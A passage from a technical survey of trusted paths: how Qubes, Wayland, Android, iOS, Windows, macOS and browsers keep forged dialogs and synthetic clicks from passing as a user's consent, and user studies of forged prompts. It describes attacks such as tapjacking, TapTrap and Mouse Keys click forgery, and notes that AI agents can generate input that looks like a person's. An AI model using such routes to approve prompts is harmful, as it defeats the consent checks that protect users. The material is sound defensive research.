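Even a user who checked the outermost frame would have given away the passphrase. In another attack from the same bulletin, a child window (one embedded in another window) could cover the frame that the daemon had drawn on its parent and display a different colour there. The repaired daemon refuses to change the flag on a window that is visible or has children, unless the daemon itself first hides the window and clears the flag.

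Qubes addresses the problem that Shapiro and colleagues identified by giving users a rule they can learn. The rule holds only if every window has a real frame, which was harder to guarantee when two programs drew the frames.

### What Wayland changed

Wayland, which has replaced X11 as the default display protocol on the main Linux desktops, isolates programs from each other in ways X11 did not. Each program sends the compositor images of its own windows and receives only the input meant for them. The core protocol has no request that lets a program read another program's window or send it keystrokes.

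Some of this protection depended on the graphics software below the compositor. Peres noted in 2014 that one method of sharing images identified each by an easily guessed 32-bit number, so another program in the same account could read or change the image. A newer method fixed this. Older X11 programs run on a Wayland desktop through a compatibility server called Xwayland, but those that share a server can still spy on each other.

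The separation also blocked legitimate accessibility tools and programs that take screenshots or generate input, as Dodier-Lazaro and Peres point out in *Security in Wayland-based desktop environments*. Compositors therefore need controlled exceptions, much as Windows needed UIAccess.

Wayland does not require trusted window labels. Many programs draw their own title bars and borders. Some compositors offer to draw them instead, but an ordinary title bar is not a security mark. The Qubes forum thread *Client Side Decorations* explains that Qubes cannot let a VM control its own border, because the VM could then pose as a more trusted one.

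An ordinary Linux desktop also lacks a reliable name to put on the label. In a discussion among Wayland developers, *Proxying Wayland for security* (pq, 2021) called defining and recognising a program's identity the foremost problem. The compositor knows which connection a window came from, but one program may load its code into another in the same account. If the program is a script, the compositor may see only the name of the interpreter, such as Python. Qubes avoids this problem because the user creates and names each VM, and each GUI daemon serves only one VM.

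*Managing Authorisation and Authentication UIs in a Wayland-Based Linux* (2014) describes forged password dialogs as the hardest attack to prevent, even with Wayland's isolation. It proposes displaying a shared secret in genuine dialogs. This is more practical under Wayland because ordinary programs cannot copy the secret from the screen.

Coloured borders are also possible under Wayland. *Proxying Wayland for untrusted clients* proposes a small program that would sit between applications and the compositor, discard any request it did not recognise and add borders like those in Qubes. According to the proposal, the popular compositors lack such controls because their developers had concentrated on reproducing the features of their X11 predecessors.

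## Drawing permission dialogs and taking confirmations on phones

A phone app usually fills the screen, which leaves little room for coloured borders like those in Qubes. Android and iOS instead protect particular decisions, such as whether an app may use the camera or the user's location. An app can request access, but a separate system process draws the dialog and receives the user's answer.

### From the request to the recorded decision

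On Android, a request for the camera proceeds as follows:

1. The app calls a system function and names the permission it wants.
2. Android opens the permission controller, a system app, which draws the dialog in its own window. The dialog names the requesting app and the permission.
3. The user taps a button, and Android delivers the tap to the permission controller.
4. The permission controller has the system record the decision. The requesting app learns only the result.
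5. Whenever the app tries to open the camera, the system checks the record.

iOS works in much the same way, except that its alerts include a sentence in which the developer explains why the app wants access. The requester therefore writes part of a genuine dialog. A dishonest developer can give a false reason there, but cannot change which permission the alert names or what the buttons do.

A forged copy of either dialog grants nothing, as with UAC's consent prompt for administrators. A tap on the fake "Allow" button goes to the app that drew it, so the camera stays off.

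Password prompts remain open to forgery, because drawing the genuine ones in a system process does not stop an app from drawing its own.

### False password pop-ups on iOS

For years, iOS interrupted people to ask for their Apple ID password, for example after a system update. The requests could appear in any app with little explanation, so users learned to answer them. Apple also gives developers a standard alert that can contain a password field, and alerts built with it looked like the system's own. In 2017 the developer Felix Krause showed that an app could imitate the request with a few lines of code. Apple reviews apps before publishing them, but a developer can leave the pop-up switched off until the review is over.

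Krause advised pressing the home button, which iOS handles itself and apps cannot intercept. If an app drew the pop-up, both close. A genuine prompt stays on screen because it belongs to a system process. On iPhones without a home button, swiping up from the bottom of the screen replaces pressing the button.

The home button thus served as an informal secure attention sequence, although it tests a prompt already on the screen instead of bringing up a genuine one as Ctrl+Alt+Del does. Users must also press it before typing anything, because an app can read its own password field even if the user then presses "Cancel". A safer habit, which Krause also recommended, is to dismiss every such pop-up and enter the password in the Settings app. The user then starts the exchange with the system, as Kaplan wanted Outlook's users to do with Ctrl+Alt+Del.

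### Covering a genuine dialog on Android

An attacker who cannot forge a permission decision can still try to trick the user into tapping the real button. On Android this is called tapjacking. Google's developer guide divides it into full occlusion, where an overlay covers the button and lets the tap through, and partial occlusion, where the button stays visible but the attacker covers what surrounds it.

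An Android app needs the SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW permission to draw over other apps. According to Google's guide, users have had to grant it explicitly since Android 6. However, *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) reported that Android granted it automatically, without telling the user, to apps installed from Google's Play Store. About 10% of the 4,455 top apps in the study requested it, often for floating controls such as chat bubbles.

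Their attack used this permission to obtain a more powerful one, access to Android's accessibility service. An app with that access can read what other apps display and press their buttons. The attack began with a false tutorial:

1. The malicious app opened the real accessibility settings and covered them with opaque overlays that looked like a tutorial.
2. It left a hole over the real control, so that the control appeared to be part of the tutorial.
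3. The user tapped the control. Android notified the overlays of the tap but reported its position as (0,0), to hide where the user had touched another app. Taps elsewhere landed on the overlays and came with their true position. The zeros therefore told the attacker that the user had hit the hole.
4. The app showed the next page of the tutorial and moved the hole. Three taps were enough to turn on the accessibility service.

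Android already marked any tap that had passed through another app's overlay, and the "OK" button in the accessibility settings rejected marked taps. This defence did not work when the overlay had a hole over the button, because the tap did not pass through the overlay. Fratantonio and colleagues argue that a fully visible "OK" button does not protect users if an overlay hides the warning above it.

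The mark also created a new leak. The researchers placed a stack of invisible overlays on the on-screen keyboard, one per key. When the user typed, each overlay received a notice of the tap, and the notice carried the mark if the tap had passed through an overlay higher in the stack. The pattern of marks identified the key, so an app needed only the ability to draw overlays to record passwords.

Once the accessibility service was on, the malicious app played a video of about 20 seconds. Behind the video, it installed a second app and turned on all of that app's permissions. The permission switches also rejected marked taps, but Android did not mark clicks from an accessibility service. In a separate attack, the malicious app covered Facebook's login fields with identical ones, which would also fool an AI agent working from screenshots. It then copied the stolen password into the real fields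 and pressed the real button, so the login succeeded as usual.

Fratantonio and colleagues tested the attacks on 20 people, who used the phone once with each attack and once without, in random order. Nobody suspected an attack, even after the researchers revealed that the app was malicious and let them examine the phone. Two people noticed glitches in the false login fields but did not recognise them as signs of an attack. The group was small and came from one research institution. But participants could compare the two runs, and the researchers asked them about differences, which made detection easier than in ordinary use.

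iOS has no equivalent of either permission, so an ordinary iPhone app cannot carry out these attacks.

### Removing overlays and rejecting taps

The most direct defence is to remove the overlays. Android can hide other apps' overlays while a sensitive system screen is open. Since Android 12, ordinary apps can request the same for their own screens. This works against both full and partial occlusion because nothing remains over the dialog.

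Apps can also reject taps that pass through an overlay. In *Don't allow tapjacking permisisoncontroller* (Severson, 2020), a Google developer describes turning on this filter throughout Android's permission controller. The filter covers only full occlusion, where the overlay covers the point the user taps. Android can also report that an overlay covers another part of the window, but according to Google's guide, developers must write their own code to reject taps in that case.

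According to Google's summary of Android 12, the system now automatically blocks taps when an overlay obscures an app unsafely, and apps can no longer close system dialogs. Rufino's *Cap alpha to max if SAW + FLAG_NOT_TOUCHABLE* explains that overlays are considered safe to tap through if their combined opacity where the user taps is at most 0.8, so that the user can faintly see what is underneath. This rule broke more apps than Android's developers had expected, so they capped the opacity of such overlays at the permitted maximum, which let the apps keep working.

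Hiding overlays leaves ordinary app windows in place. Once a user opens a malicious app, it can launch another app's screen and place its own screen on top, without any overlay permission. *VsyncBreaker* (Cheng, 2026) describes Android's defense, an invisible layer behind each app screen that catches taps before they pass through to a different app.

Google later restricted accessibility services in Android 16, which lets developers mark part of a screen as sensitive so that only services declared as accessibility tools can read it or press its buttons (Manuel and Clifford, *Enhancing Android security*, 2025). Any screen that already rejects taps through overlays gets this protection automatically. The bank Revolut had previously written its own defence against malicious accessibility services.

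A malicious app could falsely declare itself an accessibility tool. Manuel and Clifford write that the Play Store will reject such apps and that Google Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, will block them on users' devices. Google tries to judge what an app is for, which Windows does not do before granting UIAccess. This judgement can be wrong, and it also excludes apps with ordinary purposes. In 2017 Fratantonio and colleagues found 24 top apps that used the accessibility service. Most were password managers and other security tools, and none was designed purely for disabled people.

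### TapTrap: a dialog too faint to see

All these defences check for something on top of the dialog. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by making the dialog itself nearly invisible.

Android lets an app open another app's screen and choose the animation that introduces it, such as a slow fade-in. During the fade, the new screen is already in the foreground and receives taps, even while it is too transparent to see. A malicious app can use this to trick users into tapping the hidden screen when they mean to tap the app they still see behind it. The attack needs no permission and no overlay.

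TU Wien Informatics, where several of the researchers work, describes a game in which the player taps small bugs to collect points. The game secretly opens a browser and places the next bug where the browser's button is, so the player presses the button when tapping the bug. Such a game can obtain camera access for a malicious website, and other versions of the attack can grant permissions to the malicious app or erase the phone.

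Beer and colleagues analysed 99,705 apps from the Play Store and found that 76.3% were vulnerable, meaning that an attacker could open at least part of the app this way and collect taps. They found no app carrying out the attack. In a test with 20 people, every participant missed at least one version of the attack, though some may have noticed another.

Browser makers responded first. GitHub's *TapTrap*, a copy of the researchers' code repository, lists fixes in Chrome 135 and Firefox 136. Android itself remained vulnerable until Google made two changes:

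- In Wu (2025), in *When an opaque window has alpha < 0.5, don't let it receive touches*, Android stops delivering taps to a window that should be opaque but is currently less than half visible.
- In Wu (2025), in *Cut max duration for default transition to 1500*, the longest permitted animation falls from 3 seconds to 1.5.

The first change addresses the mismatch directly by stopping windows that the user can barely see from receiving taps. It applies only to windows declared opaque and does not cover animations that move a window instead of fading it. The shorter limit reduces the time available for those animations but does not eliminate it.

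Google (2025) rated the flaw high severity in its December security bulletin and listed Android 13 to 16 as affected. Phones with a security patch level of 1 December 2025 or later have the fix, but manufacturers must supply the update. Cheng, whose talk covers the same flaw, found it as a student in 2021 and reported it in 2023, about two years before Google fixed it.

### When the image and the input disagree

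TapTrap exploited a mismatch between what a window looked like and whether it could receive taps. Cheng describes a more general source of such mismatches. Android splits the display server's work between SurfaceFlinger, which combines the windows into the screen image, and InputDispatcher, which decides which window receives each tap. InputDispatcher relies on a list of windows that SurfaceFlinger sends it.

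SurfaceFlinger sends this list as a one-way message, without waiting for a reply. Android allows one-way messages about 508 kilobytes of memory, half the limit for ordinary ones. Cheng created a window with about 600 kilobytes of data, which fit in an ordinary message to SurfaceFlinger but was too large for SurfaceFlinger to pass on in a one-way message. The screen could then show a window that was missing from InputDispatcher's list, so a tap on it would go to whatever was underneath.

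Cheng also found a weakness in Android's exemption for its own overlays. Picture-in-picture, which keeps a small video on top of other apps, runs in a trusted system process, so Android treats its window as a trusted overlay, even though an ordinary app supplies the video. Android therefore can't reliably tell whether a window's contents are safe to place over a permission dialog by checking which process draws the window.

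### Sending the answer to separate hardware

An attacker who takes over the kernel can still display any dialog and fake any tap. Some confirmations therefore use hardware or software that the main operating system does not control. These designs differ in how much of the exchange with the user they protect.

| | Apple secure intent, for a payment | Android Protected Confirmation | Passkey or security key |
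|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | The payment details | A text supplied by the app | Usually the website's name |
| What draws it | The main operating system | Protected software outside the main operating system | The browser or operating system |
| What the user does | Presses a button twice or scans a fingerprint | Approves or cancels the text | Touches the key, or unlocks the passkey |
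| What the device signs | How the user authenticated and the type of payment | The displayed text and extra data from the app | The website's challenge and identity, and a record of the touch |

### Apple's secure intent

The Secure Enclave is a separate processor in Apple devices that holds keys and checks fingerprints and faces. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical connection from a button on the device to this processor. The user presses the button twice to confirm an operation, and even software that controls the kernel cannot imitate the press. On devices with Touch ID, the user scans a fingerprint instead. The feature is on iPhones since the iPhone X and all Macs with Apple's own processors, among other devices.

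Apple uses secure intent for Apple Pay and for pairing a Mac with a keyboard that has a fingerprint reader. On an Apple Watch, the button press reaches the Secure Enclave or the Secure Element, the chip that holds the payment cards, without passing through the main processor, according to Apple documentation quoted in Ata Distance's *Secure Intent and the Secure Element* (2021).

When the user approves a payment on an iPhone, the Secure Enclave sends the Secure Element a signed message about how the user authenticated and whether the payment is contactless or within an app. The Secure Element then authorises the payment.

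Secure intent provides a strong trusted path for the user's input but not for what the screen displays. The main operating system draws the payment details, and the message from the Secure Enclave does not record what was on the screen. An attacker who controlled the kernel could not make a payment without the user's double press, but could display a small purchase and use the press to approve a larger one. An ordinary app cannot do this, because iOS draws the real payment sheet. If an app draws a fake one, the double press has no matching payment to approve.

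### Android Protected Confirmation

Android Protected Confirmation protects the display as well. It uses the trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the phone's processor that runs its own small body of software. A bank could use it to confirm a transfer:

1. During setup, the bank's app creates a signing key reserved for confirmed messages, and the bank stores the matching public key.
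2. For each transfer, the app supplies a text to display, such as "Send £100 to Alice", and extra data, such as a fresh number from the bank.
3. Software in the trusted execution environment displays the text and waits for the user's response.
4. If the user approves, the app receives a block of data containing the displayed text and the extra data, as Google's *Android Protected Confirmation* explains. The app has the key sign this block and sends it to the bank.
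5. The bank checks the signature and compares the text with the transfer it is about to make.

According to Google's *ConfirmationPrompt*, approval shows with high confidence that the user saw the text, even if an attacker controls the kernel. A malicious app can still submit misleading text, but the signature covers that text, so a bank can refuse a transfer that the text does not describe. A fresh number in each request stops an attacker from reusing an old approval.

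Few apps adopted this design. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of a change to Android's source code, cites low adoption and high cost as the reasons for abandoning it. Each manufacturer had to maintain its own display code in the trusted execution environment, with no common version. The change describes keys that require the user to authenticate as a more widespread but less secure alternative.

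Android's developers later undid the change, which OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* calls an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Google's documentation still describes Protected Confirmation but warns that a phone may lack the necessary hardware. Apps can still use the feature, but the reversal did not make it cheaper for manufacturers to support, so a bank cannot assume that its customers' phones have it.

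### The touch on a passkey or security key

A passkey is a signing key that replaces a password on one website. It may be stored on a phone, on a computer or on a security key, a small device that usually connects by USB. At login, the website sends a random challenge. The browser combines the challenge with the website's address into a record *C*, and the device signs

*A* ‖ *H*(*C*)

where *H*(*C*) is a short fingerprint of *C*, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and *A* is the device's own record. *A* includes a fingerprint of the website's name and a bit that states whether the device has tested for user presence. On a security key, this test is usually a touch on a metal contact. A second bit records whether the device also verified the user, for instance by PIN or fingerprint.

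This solves much of the problem of forged password prompts. A false website or pop-up receives no password, and a signature made for the false site's address does not work on the genuine site. The browser checks the address, so the user does not have to judge whether the page looks right.

The touch requirement stops malware from using a security key while nobody is near it. But most security keys have no display, and their light flashes in the same way for every request. Malware that controls the computer could wait until the user expects to log in to one website, then send the key a request for another, which the user's touch would approve. The browser and operating system supply both the website name shown on the screen and the one in the data the key signs, so an attacker who controls them can make the two differ.

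An ordinary passkey signature also contains no description of a transaction. To get approval for a payment or an AI agent's action, a website can derive the challenge from the details of that payment or action, which ties the signature to them. The user still depends on the browser or operating system to display those details accurately.

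## Telling hardware input from synthetic input

The button used for Apple's secure intent has its own connection to protected hardware. On an ordinary desktop computer, people answer prompts with a keyboard and mouse whose signals pass through the operating system, where programs can generate the same signals. A system that treats a click as a person's consent therefore needs a way to distinguish people's clicks from those generated by programs.

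### Why systems let software press keys

Accessibility tools, remote support and software testing depend on synthetic input. A speech recognition program, for example, turns the spoken words "press Enter" into a press of the Enter key. Apple's *Quartz Event Services* links one of the macOS tools for observing and altering input to Section 508, the US law that requires federal agencies to make their technology accessible.

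Assistive tools work best if a word processor responds to a dictated Enter exactly as it does to a typed one, without special code for each device. Operating systems therefore usually add synthetic events near the start of the input stream, before deciding which window should receive them. The click that reaches a program typically includes a position and a button, but not its source.

### Windows: SendInput and the injected flag

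In *You can't simulate keyboard input with PostMessage, revisited* (2025), Microsoft's Raymond Chen compares posting a false WM_KEYDOWN message to a prank call, which works only if the recipient doesn't check. He describes a program that also monitored the keyboard through a hook. The posted messages arrived through a different queue and didn't trigger the hook, so the program's two records of the keyboard didn't match and it malfunctioned. Chen's *Simulating input via WM_CHAR messages may fake out the recipient* (2011) describes a reader's program that typed into Notepad by posting messages. The screen saver still started because Windows had registered no input.

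The SendInput function imitates hardware input more convincingly. Chen (2010), in *How do I simulate input without SendInput?*, calls it a "backdoor into the same input mechanism" that keyboard and mouse drivers use. Windows then routes the event as if it came from a device. UIPI can still block a call, but according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*, the failure doesn't indicate that UIPI was the reason.

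Chen notes that the window manager in Windows tracks whether input came from hardware or from SendInput, and that a system setting determines whether SendInput can delay the screen saver. Other programs can find out the source of the input in two ways.

The first is a low-level keyboard hook, which lets a program inspect each key event before Windows delivers it. Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* lists one flag for events injected by any process and another for events injected from a lower integrity level. Ordinary WM_KEYDOWN messages contain neither flag, so a program without a hook does not receive them.

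A hook is an unreliable basis for a security check. According to Microsoft's *LowLevelKeyboardProc function*, recent versions of Windows 10 give a hook at most one second to respond. If the hook takes longer, Windows passes the event on without waiting for it. Windows can also remove a slow hook, and the program has no way to find out.

The second way, available since Windows 8, is for the program to ask for the source of the message it is currently handling. The function for this, described in Microsoft's *GetCurrentInputMessageSource*, resembles the one Paget had proposed in response to shatter attacks. It can return hardware, injected, system or unavailable. But Microsoft's *INPUT_MESSAGE_ORIGIN_ID* explains that "hardware" also covers input injected by programs with the UIAccess flag, so that result does not prove that anyone touched a device. Microsoft presumably wanted accessibility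 tools to work even with programs that reject injected input.

Programs that reject injected input can shut out legitimate users. In the driver developers' forum thread *Method of sending a physical key press upon receiving a simulated keypress*, someone needed a script to send the F12 key to assistive software that discarded every key press with the injected flag. They asked how to write a driver that would turn simulated key presses into "real" ones. This is possible because Windows treats what a keyboard driver reports as hardware input, so an attacker who could install a driver could also bypass the filter.

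### The January 2026 change to Windows credential dialogs

In January 2026 Microsoft stopped leaving this decision to individual programs for one important kind of window, the dialogs in which Windows asks for credentials. Microsoft's *New behavior restricting certain applications to autofill credentials* (2026), support article KB5080542, explains that after any Windows update released on or after 13 January, these dialogs accept input only from trusted local sources. It names three:

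- physical keyboards
- trusted accessibility programs with UIAccess
- programs running with administrator rights

The change applies to Windows 10, Windows 11 and Windows Server from 2016 onwards. It stopped programs from filling in saved passwords and caused scripts that logged in to other machines to stall at the dialog. It also prevented remote support technicians from typing into the dialog through screen-sharing tools such as Microsoft Teams.

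Microsoft describes the change as intentional protection against "untrusted input injection" and refers readers to the vulnerability CVE-2026-20824. Windows Report's *Microsoft Locks Down Login Prompts After Windows Hello Injection Flaw* gives a different number, CVE-2026-20804. Microsoft's record for CVE-2026-20824, *Windows Remote Assistance Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw as medium severity, 5.5 out of 10, and does not mention keystrokes. *Windows Remote Assistance Flaw Bypasses Mark of the Web* (Underhill, January 2026) describes it as a way around the warning label that Windows attaches to downloaded files.

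The most detailed account of how the restriction works comes from customers of UiPath, a company whose software robots operate business applications through their windows. In the UiPath forum thread *Cannot access application 'credentialuibroker.exe'*, one customer found that the process showing the dialog ran slightly above medium integrity level, while UiPath's processes ran at medium. UiPath's product team confirmed that Windows updates had changed the dialog's level. With the dialog at that higher level, UIPI alone would block input from ordinary programs, and Windows would not have to examine the source of each key press. This explanation also fits the exceptions, because UIAccess and elevated programs can send input to windows at that level.

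If this explanation is right, the dialog distinguishes programs by their privileges but does not check whether a person is typing. An elevated program can still enter a password with nobody at the keyboard.

Microsoft's release notes for the Windows 11 update, *January 13, 2026—KB5074109* (2026), did not mention the change until 12 February. The update also contained a bug, since fixed, that made some Remote Desktop sign-ins fail, so administrators could easily mistake the new restriction for another bug. On the UiPath forum, one customer reported removing the security update from a server, and another reported installing two emergency updates without success. A third warned that a fix suggested there, changing a User Account Control policy, would make every program run with administrator rights if the robot's account was an administrator.

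Microsoft told administrators to update their applications to authenticate through supported Windows interfaces instead of typing into credential dialogs. Until then, they could run the affected application as an administrator, but only in "tightly controlled environments" where it handles trusted inputs, data and endpoints. A computer-use agent that reads web pages or e-mail does not meet this condition, because its inputs include text written by strangers. For screen sharing, a Microsoft notice copied into the forum thread also suggested temporarily switching to an accessibility program such as Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-support tool.

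UiPath released a version whose robots can run at the dialog's integrity level. The fix works only for unattended robots. To build an automation around the dialog, developers must run the design program and all other UiPath processes as administrator. One customer whose robot reached its target through an intermediate server reported that the first connection now worked but the second still failed.

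### Linux: X11, uinput and Wayland

Under X11, a program can ask the X server to deliver an event to another program's window. The server sets a flag called send_event on every event delivered this way, and the sender cannot clear it. The terminal program xterm ignores such events by default, so another program cannot use this method to type commands into it.

The X server treats events from XTEST, an X11 extension written for automated testing, as if they had come from a device, and leaves their send_event flag unset. Any program that can connect to the server can normally use XTEST, so checking the flag stops only programs that use XSendEvent instead. The server attributes XTEST events to a virtual keyboard or pointer with "XTEST" in its name. Programs that use the newer X input extension can look up the device, but most programs do not check.

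A program can also use a Linux kernel interface called uinput to create a virtual device. It chooses the device's name and manufacturer number, then writes key presses to it. The kernel lists the device as virtual, so an administrator can recognise it, but passes its key presses on like those of any other keyboard. Because uinput operates below the display server, it works under X11, under Wayland and on a text console. By default, access usually requires administrator rights, but some packages, such as those that support game controllers, give access to whoever is logged in.

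Under Wayland, remote-control and accessibility programs need an exception before they can send input. On the main desktops, a program can ask a system service called the remote desktop portal for permission to control the keyboard and pointer, and the service prompts the user. If the user agrees, the program sends its events over a separate connection to the compositor, typically through a library called libei.

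The compositor can therefore identify synthetic events and the connection each came from. It can refuse them at a password prompt or cut the connection when the screen locks. The program that receives a key press does not get this information, because the compositor delivers hardware and synthetic events in the same form. The protection also depends on the compositor, since some let programs create virtual keyboards without asking the user.

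Such a permission prompt must itself refuse synthetic input, or a program that already controls the pointer could use it to approve further requests.

### macOS: blocking clicks on security prompts

Malware on macOS has used this method. In Objective-See's *Synthetic Reality* (2018), the security researcher Patrick Wardle describes Genieo, adware that installed itself as a Safari browser extension. When macOS asked for approval, Genieo located the prompt on the screen, moved the pointer there and clicked "Allow". In 2011, another program, DevilRobber, used a script to approve access to the keychain, where macOS stores passwords.

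Apple responded by having certain prompts check who had sent each click. On macOS High Sierra, the prompt for approving a kernel extension (code that runs inside the kernel) ignored a mouse click unless it came from the system, which has process number 0, or from the prompt's own process. Wardle defeated this check with Mouse Keys, an accessibility feature that lets people control the pointer from the keyboard:

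1. A program opened the accessibility settings and clicked the box that turns on Mouse Keys. Apple had not protected this box from synthetic clicks.
2. The program moved the pointer over the prompt's "Allow" button.
3. It generated a press of the 5 key on the number pad, which Mouse Keys treats as a mouse click.
4. macOS converted the key press into a click and recorded itself as the sender, so the prompt accepted it.

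Apple fixed this flaw, but Wardle found another by accident while testing the fix. A normal click consists of a "mouse down" event and a "mouse up" event. He had pasted a line of code twice, so his program sent two "mouse down" events. macOS changed the second to "mouse up" and again recorded itself as the sender, which allowed the click to approve a kernel extension. In both cases, the system replaced an event from an untrusted program with one of its own and lost the original source. Checking an event's source is reliable only if the system preserves that source whenever it converts or corrects the event.

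The prompts for access to the user's location, contacts and calendar had no such check and accepted any synthetic click. A user at the computer might notice the pointer moving, but Wardle showed that malware could wait until the user was away and turn the screen brightness down to zero, and the prompts would still work.

macOS Mojave, released in 2018, ignored synthetic events everywhere unless the user had given the sending program permission. Wardle called this "clearly the right approach", although it was likely to break many legitimate programs. But Apple also included a list of existing applications that could send events without asking. Wardle, in *A Subtle Code-Signing Issue*, shows that macOS checked the identity in such an application's digital signature but not whether anyone had changed its code or other files. The video player VLC was on the list, and it loads any plug-in it finds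 in its own folder. An attacker could add a plug-in that clicked "Allow", and macOS would still treat the program as VLC. SecurityWeek (2019) reported the flaw just before Apple's developer conference that year, and Apple later mitigated it.

An Apple engineer explains in the forum thread *Clipboard manager rejected under Guideline 2.4.5 for using CGEvent.post* that macOS has separate permissions for sending input events and for accessibility, which includes examining other programs' windows. System Settings shows both under "Accessibility". The developer who asked wanted only to press the paste shortcut for the user, but App Store reviewers twice rejected the program for using accessibility features for a purpose other than accessibility. Users likewise cannot tell from the heading which permission a program has.

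macOS gives receiving programs more information than Windows does. Wardle's slides include code that reads the sender's process number from a mouse event, so that a security tool can reject clicks on its own alerts. The number identifies the process that macOS recorded as the sender, however, so this check would also have accepted the Mouse Keys click.

### Browsers: isTrusted and user activation

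The same problem arises inside a single browser window. A web page can contain scripts from unknown people, and those scripts can create click and key events. Browsers therefore attach a property called isTrusted to each event. Buchanan (2015), in *Intent to Implement and Ship*, proposed adding it to Chrome, mainly for extensions. One of them, Password Alert, needed to distinguish the user's key presses from those created by scripts on the page. Buchanan defined the property as true if a user action generated the event and false if a script created, modified or sent it.

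Despite its name, the `isTrusted` property only distinguishes events sent by the browser from those sent by a page's scripts. It does not show whether a person or software caused an event. After a discussion among developers, van Kesteren (2016) concluded that basically any event the browser itself sends is trusted, with the `click()` function as a notable exception. Some trusted events, such as messages between windows, have nothing to do with a user's action.

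Browsers use isTrusted to decide when a page may do something intrusive, such as open a pop-up window. According to WHATWG's *User interaction*, part of the standard for HTML, a trusted event of certain types, such as a mouse press, counts as user activation. The browser records its time, *t*. The page then has "transient activation" as long as

*t* ≤ *now* < *t* + *d*

where *d* is a fixed period of at most a few seconds. The limit is short so that the user can connect the page's behaviour with the click that allowed it. Some functions also use up the activation by setting *t* to minus infinity, which makes the condition false until the next click. This stops a page from opening several pop-ups after one click. A less strict state, "sticky activation", stays true once the user has interacted with the page at all.

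A script cannot activate its own page by calling click() on a button, because the resulting event is untrusted. But the standard does not require the user's click to be related to the function it unlocks, so a page can wait for the user to click a picture and then open a pop-up.

Software outside the page can produce trusted events. Chrome's debugging interface for developers has a command, listed in React Native's reference to the interface, that sends a mouse event to the page. The browser creates this event itself, so isTrusted is true and the event can count as user activation. Developers need this to test how a page responds to real users. In a discussion among Chrome developers, Daniel (2023) reported in *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script* that the debugging interface seemed to be the only way for an extension to produce trusted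 events. Daniel wanted to give people an alternative way to control the browser and objected to having to start a debugging session to do so.

Many browser automation tools, including some that AI agents use, work through this interface. An agent can also click in the browser's window by calling an operating-system function such as SendInput. The browser receives what looks like ordinary input, so it marks the event as trusted. Either way, a website cannot use isTrusted to tell whether a person or an agent clicked "Buy".

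| Platform | Signal | Who can forge it or get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Injected flag in a low-level hook | Software that can install a keyboard driver |
| Windows 8 and later | Message source reported as "hardware" | UIAccess programs and keyboard drivers |
| Windows since January 2026 | Credential dialog accepts the input | UIAccess programs and elevated programs |
| Linux with X11 | send_event flag not set | Any program that can use XTEST |
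| Linux with Wayland | Input did not come through the portal's connection | Programs with access to uinput, or to virtual keyboards where the compositor allows them |
| macOS | Sender's process number is 0 | Programs that got the system to create the click, in flaws found in 2017 and 2018 |
| Browsers | isTrusted is true | Debugging tools and programs that can send input to the browser's window |

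### What a real key press proves

Anyone who can connect a device to the computer can get past all of these checks. A USB device reports its own type, and the operating system generally accepts one that identifies itself as a keyboard. Attackers use programmable USB sticks that do this and then type prepared commands within seconds. Some legitimate products, such as remote-control boxes for servers, also connect as keyboards and type whatever arrives over the network. If an AI agent controls such a box, the operating system treats the agent's key presses as hardware input. Confirmation buttons wired to protected hardware avoid this weakness because a new USB device has no access to that connection.

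A physical key press shows that someone was present, but not what they meant to approve. wts.dev's *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?* describes a flaw, CVE-2025-31250, that let a malicious program make macOS display a permission prompt naming one application and apply the user's answer to another. A user's genuine click on "Allow" for a familiar program could therefore give a different one access. The TapTrap attack on Android also relied on real taps, by people who could not see the dialog they were answering.

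## Testing whether people notice a missing or forged trusted path

Checking the source of input does not protect a user who types a password into a forged prompt, because the key presses are genuine. The user has to open the trusted path before entering a secret, and stop if its expected sign is missing. Researchers have simulated attacks on volunteers to test whether people do this.

### Forged password windows on a web page

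Bravo-Lillo and colleagues secretly controlled the game website that displayed their imitation password windows. Participants believed it was one of three outside sites they were reviewing.

The researchers could not ethically test the passwords that participants typed, so they asked whether the passwords were real. Participants who said no then had to decide whether the researchers could collect what they had typed, which gave anyone who had lied a reason to admit it. Of the 504 participants, 142 typed something, and 95 of those, nearly a fifth of all participants, admitted that it was their real password.

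Copies of the UAC prompt were the most successful, capturing passwords from 57 of 192 people (30%) even though they lacked the dimmed background, the most visible sign of a genuine prompt. They lacked it because a web page can dim only its own area. A repeat of one UAC version with 199 people gave a rate of 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 15% to 26%).

Some participants refused to type a password without recognising the forgery. Of the 356 people who gave reasons for not entering one, 173 suspected an attempt to steal it, and 209 worried that the software the game supposedly needed would harm their computer or steal information. A few participants found good ways to detect the forgery. One used Exposé, a Mac feature that shows all open windows, and saw that the password window was only part of the browser. Others knew that UAC on their computer never asked for a password.

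The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and may have assumed that a university would not send them to a dangerous site. A few guessed that the window was part of the study. The experiment shows how well a forgery works on people used to prompts that are easy to imitate, but not whether they would use a better trusted path if they had one.

### Removing a sign that users expect

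For *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues recruited 67 customers of a bank whose login page showed each customer an image they had chosen. The bank repeatedly told customers not to log in if the image was missing. Participants did routine tasks on a laptop at Harvard, and the researchers' software altered the login page in three successive tasks.

| Change to the login page | All participants who still entered the password | Those using their own accounts |
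|---|---|---|
| No browser signs of an encrypted connection | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Maintenance notice in place of the personal image | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page security warning before login | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The maintenance notice gave people an explanation for the missing image, as a real attacker might. The result therefore doesn't show how many would have reacted if the image had been missing without explanation.

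Participants who played an invented customer with a test account behaved significantly less securely than those using their own accounts, so role-play can make people look more careless than they are. Telling some role-players that their character cared about security produced no measurable improvement.

The university setting may also have biased the results by making participants feel safe. Three potential participants refused to sign the consent form because of security concerns. Even if those three would have withheld their passwords, most people using their own accounts entered theirs.

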